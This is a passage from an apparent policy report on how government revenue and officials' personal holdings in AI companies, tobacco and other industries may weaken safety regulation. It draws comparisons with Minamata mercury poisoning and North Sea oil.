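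The two explanations also imply different remedies. Within a month of the explosion, Salazar ordered the MMS split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. Graham and Reilly thought this did not go far enough, because the bodies still answered to the same senior official. They wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency, funded by industry fees and led by someone whose fixed term would not coincide with a president's. Carrigan doubted that separation would do much to prevent another spill, since it makes coordination harder and leaves the outside pressure in place. His *Reform in Real Time* asks whether the government's response was effective or mainly symbolic.

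### Japan Tobacco

Japan's government has an even closer connection to its tobacco industry. It turned its tobacco monopoly into a company, Japan Tobacco (JT), in 1985, but by law it must own at least a third of the shares, and the finance minister has to approve any new share offering (Japan Tobacco (2026)). The campaign group behind the Global Tobacco Index puts the finance ministry's stake at 37.56%, excluding shares that JT itself holds, and says the ministry is responsible for keeping the investment profitable.

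The same ministry is in charge of the Tobacco Business Act, which covers advertising restrictions and health warnings on packs (*Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2023*). Campaigners blame this arrangement for weak rules. JT may still advertise, packs carry no pictures of smoking-related diseases, and taxes are low. Japan has about 20 million smokers, and an estimated 200,000 people die each year from tobacco-related diseases (*Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2023*). Japanese diplomats have also lobbied foreign governments on behalf of JT's international business, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Japanese Diplomats Lobbying for JTI*.

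Dividends are a small part of what the state earns from tobacco. Cigarette taxes raise about 2 trillion yen a year for national and local governments, while the ministry's JT dividends for 2024 were about 130 billion yen. If the government sold all its shares, it would still have more than nine-tenths of this income to protect. But tax revenue doesn't always discourage safety measures, because a higher cigarette tax can reduce smoking and raise more money at the same time. Japan has increased its tax several times.

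It is also unclear how much the state's financial interest explains particular decisions. A 2018 law banned smoking in most indoor public places but exempted existing restaurants with up to 100 square metres of customer space. The health ministry originally wanted to exempt only bars of up to 30 square metres. Restaurant owners and members of the governing party led the opposition to that plan, so the ban might well have been weak even if the state had owned no shares.

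Evidence from other countries with state tobacco companies suggests that the dual mandate, to raise revenue and to set safety rules, matters more than state ownership. Thailand's government owns the country's main cigarette maker outright, yet in 2019 Thailand became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging. Its finance ministry oversees the company, while its health ministry controls packaging. In China, whose state tobacco company is the world's largest, the regulator and the company are effectively one organization, and packs carry only written warnings. The three countries' politics differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that separating revenue from safety regulation helps.

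### Federal earnings from AI chips

The US government acquired its Intel stake in August 2025, when Intel announced it would sell the government 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% holding. The government paid the $8.9 billion with grants Intel had already won (Stan, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, 2026). Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over the deal, and a judge will hear the case on December 10. The court papers suggest that the department told Intel the stake was not negotiable (TechSpot, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, 2026). If the papers are right, Intel had little structural power in 2025, when it was cutting a quarter of its workforce and needed federal money.

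The shares' value has varied widely since then. They were worth about $36 billion in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026)). *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts them at $61 billion at the June 22 peak and $24 billion in early November. At the November price, a rule that lowered Intel's shares by 5% would cost the government $1.2 billion on paper, while federal revenue is over $5 trillion a year. Intel makes chips, so a requirement to test frontier models would affect it only indirectly. The stake therefore gives the government much less reason to avoid testing rules than to avoid a cap on training runs, which could reduce demand for chips.

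Nvidia's Chinese sales create a more direct conflict. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China as a condition of getting export licences (Fortune (2025)). In December the administration let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25% share (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*). Export controls are a safeguard meant to keep the most capable chips away from China's military and AI developers, but at 25% the government earns $250 million from every $1 billion of sales it permits.

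The administration told Nvidia in July 2025, a few weeks before the 15% agreement, that it would allow the earlier sales. This timing suggests that money was not the original motive, but the revenue may still make it harder to tighten the controls again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that similar agreements could follow in other industries.

The Commerce Department now has something close to the MMS's dual mandate. It negotiated the Intel stake, enforces export controls on Nvidia's chips, and includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Separate offices handle these tasks, but Reilly objected to a similar arrangement at the Interior Department, saying that keeping revenue and safety in one department creates the perception of a conflict even when different agencies do the work (*Reorganization of Minerals Management Service raises doubts*, Government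 Executive, 2010).

There is little evidence so far that these earnings have softened enforcement. Osmonbekov reports Trump's claim that he promised Nvidia's directors that bringing Jensen Huang back would not expose the company to penalties over export controls or securities laws. That would be a large concession, but Osmonbekov attributes the intervention to Huang's importance to Nvidia and Trump's attention to the stock market. Both are more plausible motives than the federal government's share of revenue from sales to China.

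### California's budget and its AI bills

California depends on AI revenue far more than the federal government does. Personal income tax supplies well over half of the state's general fund, and the top 1% of earners usually pay at least 40% of it. Many of them are paid partly in technology shares. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in 2024 that share-based pay at a few large technology companies, including Nvidia, produced about a tenth of the state's income tax withholding. Unlike the federal government, which can borrow, California has to balance its budget, so a fall in share prices can lead to spending cuts within a year.

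If revenue were decisive, California's governor would be more reluctant to regulate AI than the president. In September 2024, Gavin Newsom did veto a safety bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. Earlier that month, he had publicly worried that it could discourage the industry.

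A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. AI share prices had risen a lot by then, so the state probably had more revenue at stake than when he vetoed the earlier bill.

The main difference was that SB 53 would cost companies much less, because it dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. That fits the idea that dependence blocks only costly rules. But Newsom may simply have thought SB 53 was the better bill, since a group of experts he had asked for advice after the veto recommended more transparency. Either way, dependence did not stop him from imposing binding duties of a kind Trump has refused to support, even though California had more to lose.

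### Would public ownership bring control?

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public half ownership of large AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. Sanders argued that this would share the profits and let the government block decisions that could harm Americans (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). With half the votes, the government could delay a dangerous model without a new licensing law, and its directors could ask for test results that the company would prefer to keep private. Unlike private investors, the government would also have a reason to consider the harm a model does to people who own no shares.

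David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the bill because he also expected ownership to bring control. He warned that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", and that a government could use AI to watch people and decide what information they see. He blamed AI executives for the proposal's popularity, saying they had stressed the technology's risks without explaining its benefits.

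Trump was more favourable than Sacks to public stakes in AI companies, but he emphasized money. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", who would benefit from AI's success and therefore "like it better". Officials had already talked to executives about voluntarily donating shares, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. In July, according to Moon (2026), Altman was proposing that the leading companies each hand over 5%. Stan (2026) noted that no legal mechanism for this existed.

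The proposals would give the government very different amounts to lose. The OpenAI figures below use the company's June valuation of $850 billion.

| Holding | Value | Paper loss if a rule lowers the price by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Intel shares, early November 2026 | $24 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 50% of OpenAI | $425 billion | $21 billion |

Sanders's plan would create by far the largest financial conflict of interest, but it would also give the government the most control. A donated 5% stake would create a smaller conflict and probably give the government almost no control. If the stake paid a dividend to every household, voters would also have a personal reason to oppose costly rules, which is close to what Trump said he hoped for. Abdullahi (2026) raised the question of regulatory conflicts in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake,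 Report Says*. The government might also treat companies unequally, because Anthropic was not taking part in the plan (Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026)), and a government that owned part of OpenAI would gain if it regulated Anthropic more strictly.

A government stake can bring little formal control. In the Intel deal, the government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it has some informal influence. Before Intel announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, its chief executive phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who approved (Semafor, *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale*, 2026).

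The government may learn little about a company's safety problems even when it owns a large stake. In the financial crisis of 2008–09, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company, and it later lost roughly $10 billion on the shares (Fortune (2025)). It sold the last of them in December 2013. Two months later, GM began to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which the company eventually linked to 124 deaths. Some GM employees had known about the problem for years, but it had not come to light while the government was a shareholder. Government ownership doesn't seem to have caused the regulator's leniency, because the federal car-safety agency had declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any of GM.

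Governments can also get control without a share of the profits. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the Trump administration demanded a "golden share", which lets the government veto certain company decisions but pays no dividend. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government stop the release of a dangerous model without giving it a financial interest in the model's sales. The president would still have to be willing to use the veto while the rest of the economy depended on AI.

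## What officeholders own, what the law allows and whether it changes decisions

Federal law makes it a crime for most executive officials to work on decisions that affect their own investments, but it does not cover the president. It also lets other officials keep index funds that now have nearly half their money in AI companies. President Trump owned between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia shares in August 2026, and his sons have business interests in other AI companies. Some studies suggest that holdings like these influence decisions. But Trump already opposed AI rules and cared about the stock market before he had a large stake in Nvidia.

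### The criminal statute and the president's exemption

The main rule is section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code. Officials break it if they take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Both making a decision and advising on it count as taking part. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or a prospective employer count as the official's own. An official can break the law without meaning to profit, and even if the decision was good for the public. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation, but prosecutors rarely use the law. TRAC, a research centre that collects federal court records, listed two prosecutions under section 208 for the 2026 fiscal year in its August data.

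Whether the conflict-of-interest law applies depends partly on what counts as a "particular matter". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2021) limits the term to matters that focus on specific people or companies, or on a clearly identifiable class of them. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants counts, for example, but a change to safety rules for every employer in the country doesn't. A duty to submit frontier models for testing would probably count, since it would apply to only a few developers.

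The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's investment. A testing rule would clearly have such an effect on shares in a developer such as Anthropic. The effect on Nvidia is less certain, because its sales would fall only if developers bought fewer chips in response. The statute therefore applies mainly to officials who can help or hurt a company they have invested in. It largely does not cover losses an official would suffer through the wider economy, even though economic dependence works mainly that way.

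Section 202 of the same title excludes the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges from the terms "officer" and "employee" in section 208. The usual justification is that a president who had to step aside from a decision could not carry out the duties the Constitution assigns to the office. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics adviser under George W. Bush, said of Trump's share trading, "If he were defense secretary, he would be committing a crime." He conceded that the law allows Trump to do it but called it a fundamental breach of trust (WHIO's *Trump discloses thousands of stock trades* (2026)).

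Officials whom the law does cover can deal with a conflict in several ways:

- They can recuse themselves, which means taking no part in the matter.
- They can sell the investment. If they reinvest the money in government bonds or diversified funds, they can usually postpone the tax on their gain.
- They can ask for a conflict-of-interest waiver, which is written permission to work on the matter anyway. The person who appointed them must decide in advance that the investment is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect their work. The public can request a copy.
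- They can rely on a general exemption from the Office of Government Ethics, which covers investments that it considers too remote or too small to matter.

Senior officials, including the president, must also publish their holdings every year and report most share trades within 45 days. They have to give only a broad range for the value of each trade, as the news site NOTUS pointed out when it covered Trump's trades. One range runs from $5 million to $25 million, so the public often cannot tell how large a holding is.

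### An official with $1 million in an index fund

Suppose an official who works on AI policy has $1 million in an S&P 500 index fund. By Bianco's broad count, AI companies make up 48.68% of the index, so about $487,000 of the official's money is in those companies, including about $80,000 in Nvidia. A safety rule that lowered AI share prices by 5% would cost the official about $24,000, more than even a cabinet secretary earns in a month.

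The official can still write the rule, because section 208 has an exemption for diversified funds. Under the regulations, a fund is diversified if it has no "stated policy of concentrating its investments" in one industry, business or foreign country. An S&P 500 fund's policy is to track 500 large companies, so it qualifies however much of its value ends up in one industry.

The rules can bar an official with less at stake while allowing one with more to take part. A colleague who owned no funds but had $20,000 of Nvidia shares would be above the $15,000 limit that has long applied to small direct holdings, and so could not work on an export licence for Nvidia without a waiver. If the decision moved Nvidia's share price by 5%, the colleague would gain or lose $1,000, while the official with the index fund, who could take part freely, would gain or lose $4,000.

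A fund that specializes in chipmakers or AI companies doesn't qualify as diversified. Officials can keep such a fund and work on matters that affect its holdings only if they have no more than $50,000 in funds of that kind.

There are good reasons for the exemption. The owner of an index fund can't choose which shares the fund buys, and if investors move money from AI to other companies, the rest of the fund may gain. Without the exemption, hardly anyone with ordinary retirement savings could work on economic policy. But the Office of Government Ethics issued the rule in 1996, long before companies connected with one technology made up half of the index. It is no longer true of AI that any one industry is a minor part of a diversified fund, as the rule assumes.

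Requiring these officials to recuse themselves would probably not help much. It would leave decisions about AI to people who own no shares, or to the president, whom the law exempts. Officials with index funds also have roughly the same financial interest as the many voters who save through them, so their personal motive is hard to separate from the political one.

### President Trump's Nvidia shares

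News reports give very different figures for Trump's Nvidia shares because some estimate what he owned on a particular date, some count only his purchases, and others add purchases and sales together. *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes CNBC's analysis of all his trades. *Trump's Nvidia Connections Run Deeper Than Stock Holdings* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the New York Times' count of his purchases, and *Trump’s Nvidia stake ballooned to as much as US$62m* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the Washington Post's estimate of his latest holdings.

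| What the figure measures | Date or period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Shares owned | End of 2024 | $615,000 to $1.3 million |
| Shares owned | End of 2025 | $12.5 million to $58 million |
| Shares owned | End of August 2026 | $13 million to $62 million |
| Purchases of shares and bonds (at least 80) | Since January 2025 | Up to $80.5 million |
| Purchases and sales of shares (at least 103) | January 2025 to August 2026 | $27 million to $97.5 million |

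Only the figures for shares owned show how much he could lose. An account that buys $1 million of shares, sells them and buys them back has made $3 million of trades but owns only $1 million of shares. The broad reporting ranges add uncertainty. A single purchase in August 2025, reported as $5 million to $25 million, accounts for $20 million of the $70.5 million gap between CNBC's lowest and highest totals.

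Even on the most cautious reading, his Nvidia stake grew more than ninefold during 2025. The share price rose much less, so most of the growth must have come from purchases.

White House spokesman Davis Ingle told ABC News (*Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock*, 2026) that outside financial institutions manage all of Trump's shares and bonds. He said the institutions use computer models that copy indexes such as the Schwab 1000, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence what they buy or when.

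Much of the trading fits this account. Lee, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s 3,711 trades point to multiple stock-market strategies*, examined the trades Trump disclosed for the first three months of 2026. About 90% of the hundreds of companies in the filing were also in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. Many trades were on days when index providers changed their lists. Sales were common on days when the market fell, as expected if a manager was selling losing shares to reduce a client's tax bill. CNBC found that Nvidia was one of Trump's three largest individual holdings at the end of 2025, but it would be near the top of almost any portfolio that copies a large US index.

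The filing marked 625 of the 3,711 trades as "unsolicited", meaning that the broker did not initiate them, and these look less like the work of a model that automatically follows an index. Nearly all were in March, most were purchases, and they surged on the first trading day after the United States attacked Iran. The label doesn't show who initiated them, and it could have been another outside manager.

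Critics have focused on trades made close to policy decisions. Quartz (2026) mentions that Trump's accounts bought $500,000 to $1 million of Nvidia shares on January 6, 2026, about a week before the Commerce Department allowed exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. This timing is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, because the accounts traded Nvidia shares about once every six days. If those trades had been randomly timed, the chance of at least one in the week before any given decision would have been about 70%. The trades were clustered, which lowers this chance, but some were still likely to fall close to decisions by coincidence.

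Some of the trades were also poorly timed. Trump's accounts sold up to $1 million of Nvidia shares four days before he announced that the company could sell its H200 chip in China. Bruce Sacerdote, an economist who has studied trading by members of Congress, told Lee and colleagues that he had found no strong evidence that Trump was beating the market.

Trump's shares could influence policy even if he never chose any of them or profited from inside information, because his disclosure reports list what he owns. A blind trust deals with this problem by hiding its investments from the owner. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton used blind trusts, and Barack Obama kept his money in diversified funds. According to The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026), much of Trump's wealth is in a trust that he can revoke at any time and whose sole trustee is his son Donald Trump Jr.

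### His sons' companies

The New York Times found about ten links between Nvidia and the Trump family's businesses, and SBS News' *NYT* (2026) describes the main ones. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, an investment firm with stakes in SpaceX, the AI start-up Reflection AI and the data-centre developer Crusoe. Nvidia has invested in many of the same companies. Eric Trump is chief strategy officer of American Bitcoin, whose parent company, Hut 8, plans to build a large data centre in Texas with Nvidia's latest systems. Both sons have put their own money into investment vehicles focused on AI, cryptocurrency and drones, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Daily Beast.

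The stake in SpaceX is the most relevant to safety rules because SpaceX develops frontier models, so a testing requirement would apply to it directly. But Elon Musk, who runs the company, joined the September call for more oversight, so a SpaceX investor would not necessarily want the president to reject it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who is due to lead the Senate's investigations subcommittee, said these ties created serious conflicts of interest. Nvidia and 1789 Capital both replied that the overlap between their investments was unintentional. 1789 Capital also said the overlap was natural because Nvidia is involved in so much of the AI industry, and that Donald Trump Jr. mostly raises money and handles marketing. Section 208 would not cover the sons' investments even if it applied to presidents, because it covers the interests of minor children but not adult children.

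AI seems to be a fairly small part of the family's fortune. Businesses the Trumps launched after the 2024 election had brought them at least $4 billion in proceeds and paper wealth by January 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Family Businesses Rake in $4 Billion After His Reelection* (2026). Even $62 million of Nvidia shares would be less than 2% of that. But the value of the sons' AI interests is not public and could be much larger than the president's Nvidia stake.

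### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He was a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. Section 208 covers such employees, so he needed a waiver to advise on industries in which he still had investments. The White House gave him two in 2025, first for cryptocurrency and then for AI.

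Before and after taking the job, Sacks and his firm disposed of more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and related investments, and he sold shares in large technology companies. But in November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. His public filings did not give the value of his remaining AI stakes or the dates of his sales, so outsiders could not calculate how much he might gain from his own advice.

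Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, said the waivers lacked a proper analysis of the conflict. Senator Elizabeth Warren also objected to Sacks's dual role. Sacks called the Times article a "nothing burger" and said his team had already disproved its accusations. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for special government employees, ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investments to sell, and government service had cost him money.

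The count of 449 probably exaggerates the conflict. Nearly every software company now has some connection to AI, and a start-up that only uses a frontier model would not have to submit one for testing. Some of these companies might benefit from a rule that made the models they buy more reliable. But most would lose value if investors became less enthusiastic about AI in general, and for a venture capitalist that could be a larger risk than any single regulation.

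The legal test for a waiver also favors very rich officials, because the person granting it usually considers the size of the investment relative to the official's total wealth. A $10 million stake is 1% of a $1 billion fortune, so it may seem unlikely to affect the official's judgement. A $50,000 stake is 10% of the wealth of a civil servant with $500,000. The civil servant may have more reason to worry about a loss, but the billionaire has 200 times as much money at stake and probably far more influence over policy.

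Sacks's case also shows that restrictions on officials cover only part of the problem. After he left the government, section 208 no longer prevented him from lobbying for his own investments, and he still had enough access to object by phone to the AI order Trump was about to sign in May 2026.

### Studies of holdings and decisions

Most of the research is about Congress, whose members vote in public and disclose their investments. In *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (2019), Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent compared members' votes on the $700 billion rescue of the financial industry in 2008 with the investments they had disclosed. Members who had more of their own money in financial companies were more likely to support the rescue.

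Jordan Carr Peterson and Christian Grose studied financial regulation more broadly in *The Private Interests of Public Officials* (2021) and also found that members' personal investments helped predict their votes. Votes on regulation are a closer parallel to AI policy than votes on the rescue, because they decide whether an industry bears the cost of a rule rather than whether it receives money.

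The rescue also shows the limits of explaining votes by members' holdings. The House of Representatives rejected it on September 29, 2008, by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 9% that day. Four days later the House passed an amended version by 263 votes to 171. Members' holdings may help to explain who was inclined to vote yes, but they can hardly have changed enough in four days to produce 58 more yes votes. Fear of a wider collapse, together with the tax cuts and the increase in deposit insurance that Congress had added, is a better explanation. The fall in the market did hurt members' own portfolios, though, so it may have increased both their fear of a collapse and their concern for their own investments.

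There is less evidence about executive officials. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal examined the disclosures of about 12,000 senior officials at 50 federal agencies between 2016 and 2021. More than 2,600 of them owned shares in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time. This shows how common such conflicts are, but not whether the officials treated those companies more favorably.

The best evidence on that comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether drugs are safe and effective. Section 208 applies to these experts while they serve, and the agency has often given them waivers. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. She compared members who had financial ties to drug companies, such as shares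 or consulting fees, with members who had none:

- Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it. That is enough to turn a 50% chance of a favourable vote into 60%.
- Members who served on that company's own advisory boards, and had no ties to its competitors, had about five times the odds. This would turn a 50% chance into 83%.
- Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were no more likely to vote for the drug than members without any ties.

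This is a closer parallel to AI testing than the votes in Congress are, since the members were judging the safety of particular products. It suggests that a waiver for an official with a stake in one AI developer is riskier than a waiver for an official with stakes in several. But a decision about one drug often helps one company at its rivals' expense, while a cap on training runs would hurt most AI developers together. An official with stakes in all of them would still have a reason to oppose the cap.

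### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

Officials may own AI shares because they already expect AI to be safe and profitable. That expectation also gives them a reason to oppose regulation, so owning shares and opposing regulation would be correlated even if the shares had no influence on officials' decisions.

Suppose that of 100 officials, 50 are optimistic about AI and 50 are pessimistic. Forty of the optimists own AI shares, as do 10 of the pessimists. Within each group, owners and non-owners oppose a safety rule at the same rate, which is 90% for optimists and 20% for pessimists.

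| | Own AI shares | Own no AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists who oppose the rule | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Pessimists who oppose the rule | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All who oppose the rule | 38 of 50 (76%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Owners are more than twice as likely to oppose the rule, even though, by assumption, owning shares changed nobody's mind. A researcher who knew each official's beliefs could compare optimists who own shares with optimists who don't, and would find them equally likely to oppose it. In practice, researchers have to use substitutes for beliefs, such as party or voting record. These may work fairly well for banking, which has divided the parties for decades, but they are a poor guide to what someone thinks of AI.

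Sacks illustrates the problem. He made his career investing in technology companies and would probably have opposed strict AI rules even if he had sold every share. The FDA study has the same problem to some degree, because a company may choose advisers who already think well of its products.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by assigning shares at random. Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo did this with ordinary voters in *Valuing Peace* (2019). Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen participants small portfolios of Israeli or Palestinian investments and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These participants became about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for left-wing parties, which were more supportive of the peace process. Because the choice was random, earlier beliefs can't explain the difference.

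The portfolios were worth about $100 or less, too little for anyone to expect a noticeable profit from voting to protect them. Jha and Shayo concluded that owning the investments had made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict. If AI shares work in a similar way, an official who owns them might worry more about a market fall without ever thinking about personal gain. The size of a holding relative to the official's wealth, which is one factor in granting waivers, would then be a poor guide to its influence. The effect may be weaker for officials, however, because they hear about the stock market every day whether or not they own shares.

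Nobody has done a comparable experiment with executive officials, and one would be hard to justify. The nearest substitute is to follow officials who have to sell their investments when they take office. If they became more willing to regulate an industry after selling, that would be better evidence that investments influence decisions than any comparison between owners and non-owners.

### The personal motive beside the political one

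A safety rule that lowered Nvidia's shares by 5% would cost Trump between $650,000 and $3.1 million, based on his holdings in August 2026. A 5% fall in the shares of all AI companies would cost US households about $1 trillion and might lower his approval by about 0.7 percentage points. Money and approval are hard to compare, but candidates and their supporters spent billions of dollars on the 2024 presidential race to move the vote by a few points. By that standard, even a small change in public support is worth more to a president than what Trump would likely lose on Nvidia.

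His personal stake in the November intervention at Nvidia was larger. If his holdings and the share price at the start of the month were about the same as in August, the 40% fall cost him between $5 million and $25 million. He then regained between $2 million and $12 million when the shares rose 31% on the day Jensen Huang returned. Each of these sums is less than 1% of the $4 billion his family had gained from its new businesses.

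The timing also fits the political motive better. By the end of 2024, when Trump had at most $1.3 million of Nvidia shares, he had already campaigned against Joe Biden's AI order and spent a whole term boasting about the stock market. He paused his tariffs in April 2025, four months before the purchase of $5 million to $25 million of Nvidia shares. Madhani and Rugaber report that market movements have also influenced his decisions about the Iran war, which suggests that he responds to share prices even on matters largely unrelated to AI.

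At least one of Trump's decisions went slightly against his interests as a shareholder. He let Nvidia sell chips in China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, which left its owners with less profit than if he had allowed the sales without taking a share, but more than under a ban. In most decisions about AI, his shareholdings and his other reasons for acting favour the same choice, so we cannot rule out from his record that his shares made him somewhat more protective of the industry.

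Personal holdings could matter more in decisions that few people notice. An export licence or an investigation may greatly affect one company without moving the whole market, and voters are unlikely to hear about it. Holdings could also matter more for unelected advisers, who don't have to win votes. Someone like Sacks could have a much larger share of his wealth in technology than Trump does, and a fall in AI shares could hurt such an adviser far more financially than politically.

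## Safety rules delayed for industries the economy needed

Governments have sometimes let an important industry endanger people or the financial system for a decade or more after the first clear warnings. In each of the four cases below, officials or their critics cited the economy as a reason for the delay. The evidence is strongest for American cars and derivatives, because a tape and a set of meeting notes record what officials said at the time. For mercury pollution at Minamata in Japan, the evidence comes more from later testimony, and for North Sea oil, from a researcher's reconstruction.

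| Industry | What depended on it | Early warning or proposal | Main reform | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals at Minamata | A city's jobs and taxes, plastics exports | 1956 | 1968 | The company abandoned the process |
| North Sea oil | Public revenue, the balance of payments | 1965 | 1992 | A fire that killed 167 people |
| US cars | Jobs at carmakers, suppliers and dealers | 1969 | 1986 | A Supreme Court ruling |
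| US over-the-counter derivatives | Banks, and companies that insure against price changes | 1998 | 2010 | A financial crisis |

### Mercury poisoning at Minamata

The chemical company Chisso ran a factory in Minamata, a city in south-western Japan, and discharged its waste into the sea. The factory used mercury to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient of other chemicals. The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease* puts the factory's share of Japan's acetaldehyde production at about 40% in 1960. The factory also made 85% of the country's octanol, which Japan needed for plastics and had previously imported. Plastics exports helped to reduce Japan's trade deficit. The city depended on Chisso far more than the country did. The factory employed nearly a fifth of Minamata's workers and paid half of all local taxes, and a former factory manager was mayor for most of the 1950s and 1960s.

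On May 1, 1956, a doctor at the company's hospital reported several patients who had trouble walking and speaking. By November, researchers at Kumamoto University had concluded that a heavy metal in fish from the bay was poisoning people and that it probably came from the factory, but they did not yet know which metal it was.

The prefectural government could have banned the sale of the fish under the Food Sanitation Act. It asked the health ministry for advice, and the ministry replied in September 1957 that the act did not apply because there was no clear evidence that all the fish in the area were poisonous. Yet Shizuoka prefecture had used the same act against poisonous shellfish in 1950 without knowing what the poison was. A health official who advised against the ban went beyond the law to import vaccine during a polio outbreak. When a lawyer later asked why he had been so much bolder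 about polio, he answered that "Chisso never existed behind the polio outbreak".

These comparisons are better evidence than officials' general statements about growth, because the law and the quality of the evidence were similar and the main difference was the company. They also suggest that dependence can block rules that would cost companies little to follow. A ban on selling fish would not have stopped Chisso's production. According to one historian, the prefecture feared the compensation claims Chisso would face once the government officially declared the fish poisonous. Incident reporting for AI could meet the same resistance, since a report is easy to write but may help somebody sue.

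In the late 1950s, trade ministry officials demanded every week that the agency responsible for water quality never ban the factory's discharge. They argued that Japan could not achieve economic growth if a company as big as Chisso had to stop. This is the plainest statement of the dependence argument in the four cases, but the wording comes from a study published in 2000 and may be an official's recollection.

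In November 1959, a health ministry committee named organic mercury as the cause. Ikeda Hayato, the trade minister, called the conclusion "premature", according to *Has Japan Learned the Lessons of Past Pollution Crises?*, and the government disbanded the committee. Ikeda became prime minister the following year and promised to double the national income within a decade.

Some of the doubt was reasonable. Researchers had suspected three other metals before mercury, nobody could explain how the factory's inorganic mercury became organic, and there were no known patients near similar factories. But Chisso caused much of the doubt. In October 1959 the director of its hospital produced the disease in a cat by feeding it the factory's waste water, and the company kept the result secret. Two months later it installed a treatment system that did not remove the poison. Doubt is a poor explanation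 for why the government did not act after 1962, when a Kumamoto professor extracted methylmercury, the organic form that had poisoned the patients, from the factory's sludge.

The delay allowed the pollution to get much worse. Acetaldehyde production roughly quintupled between 1955 and 1960, and in 1958 Chisso moved its wastewater outlet from the bay to a river, which spread the poison along the coast. A 1960 survey found that fishermen's hair in Minamata typically had about 14 times as much mercury as hair in a city away from the pollution. The prefecture ended the surveys in 1962 and never told the fishermen their results. In 1965 a second outbreak appeared in Niigata, near a factory that used the same process, and it eventually affected over 1,500 people. By 2011 Japan had officially recognized 2,273 patients of Minamata disease, and tens of thousands more had symptoms. Nobody knows how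 many of them fell ill because of the delay, since some had eaten poisoned fish before 1956.

Chisso stopped making acetaldehyde in May 1968 because it no longer needed the process. On September 26, the government accepted that the factory's waste had caused the disease. It therefore waited until the admission could not reduce the country's production, as the dependence claim predicts. The outbreak in Niigata and a lawsuit by its victims had also made denial much harder.

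Japan's Ministry of the Environment blames the failure partly on inadequate laws at the time. But in 2004 Japan's Supreme Court held the state liable for not using the powers it had from 1960 onwards.

### North Sea oil and Piper Alpha

Britain urgently wanted oil in the mid-1970s. It was importing much more than it exported, and in 1976 it had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund. By 1984–85 the government also relied on oil for revenue. North Sea taxes and royalties brought in about £12 billion that year, roughly 8% of its total receipts. This is a far larger share than the US government has ever earned from offshore energy.

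The danger of offshore drilling in Britain was obvious from the start. In December 1965 the rig Sea Gem, which had just made the country's first offshore gas discovery, collapsed and killed 13 men. Parliament passed an offshore safety law in 1971, but detailed regulations followed slowly while production grew.

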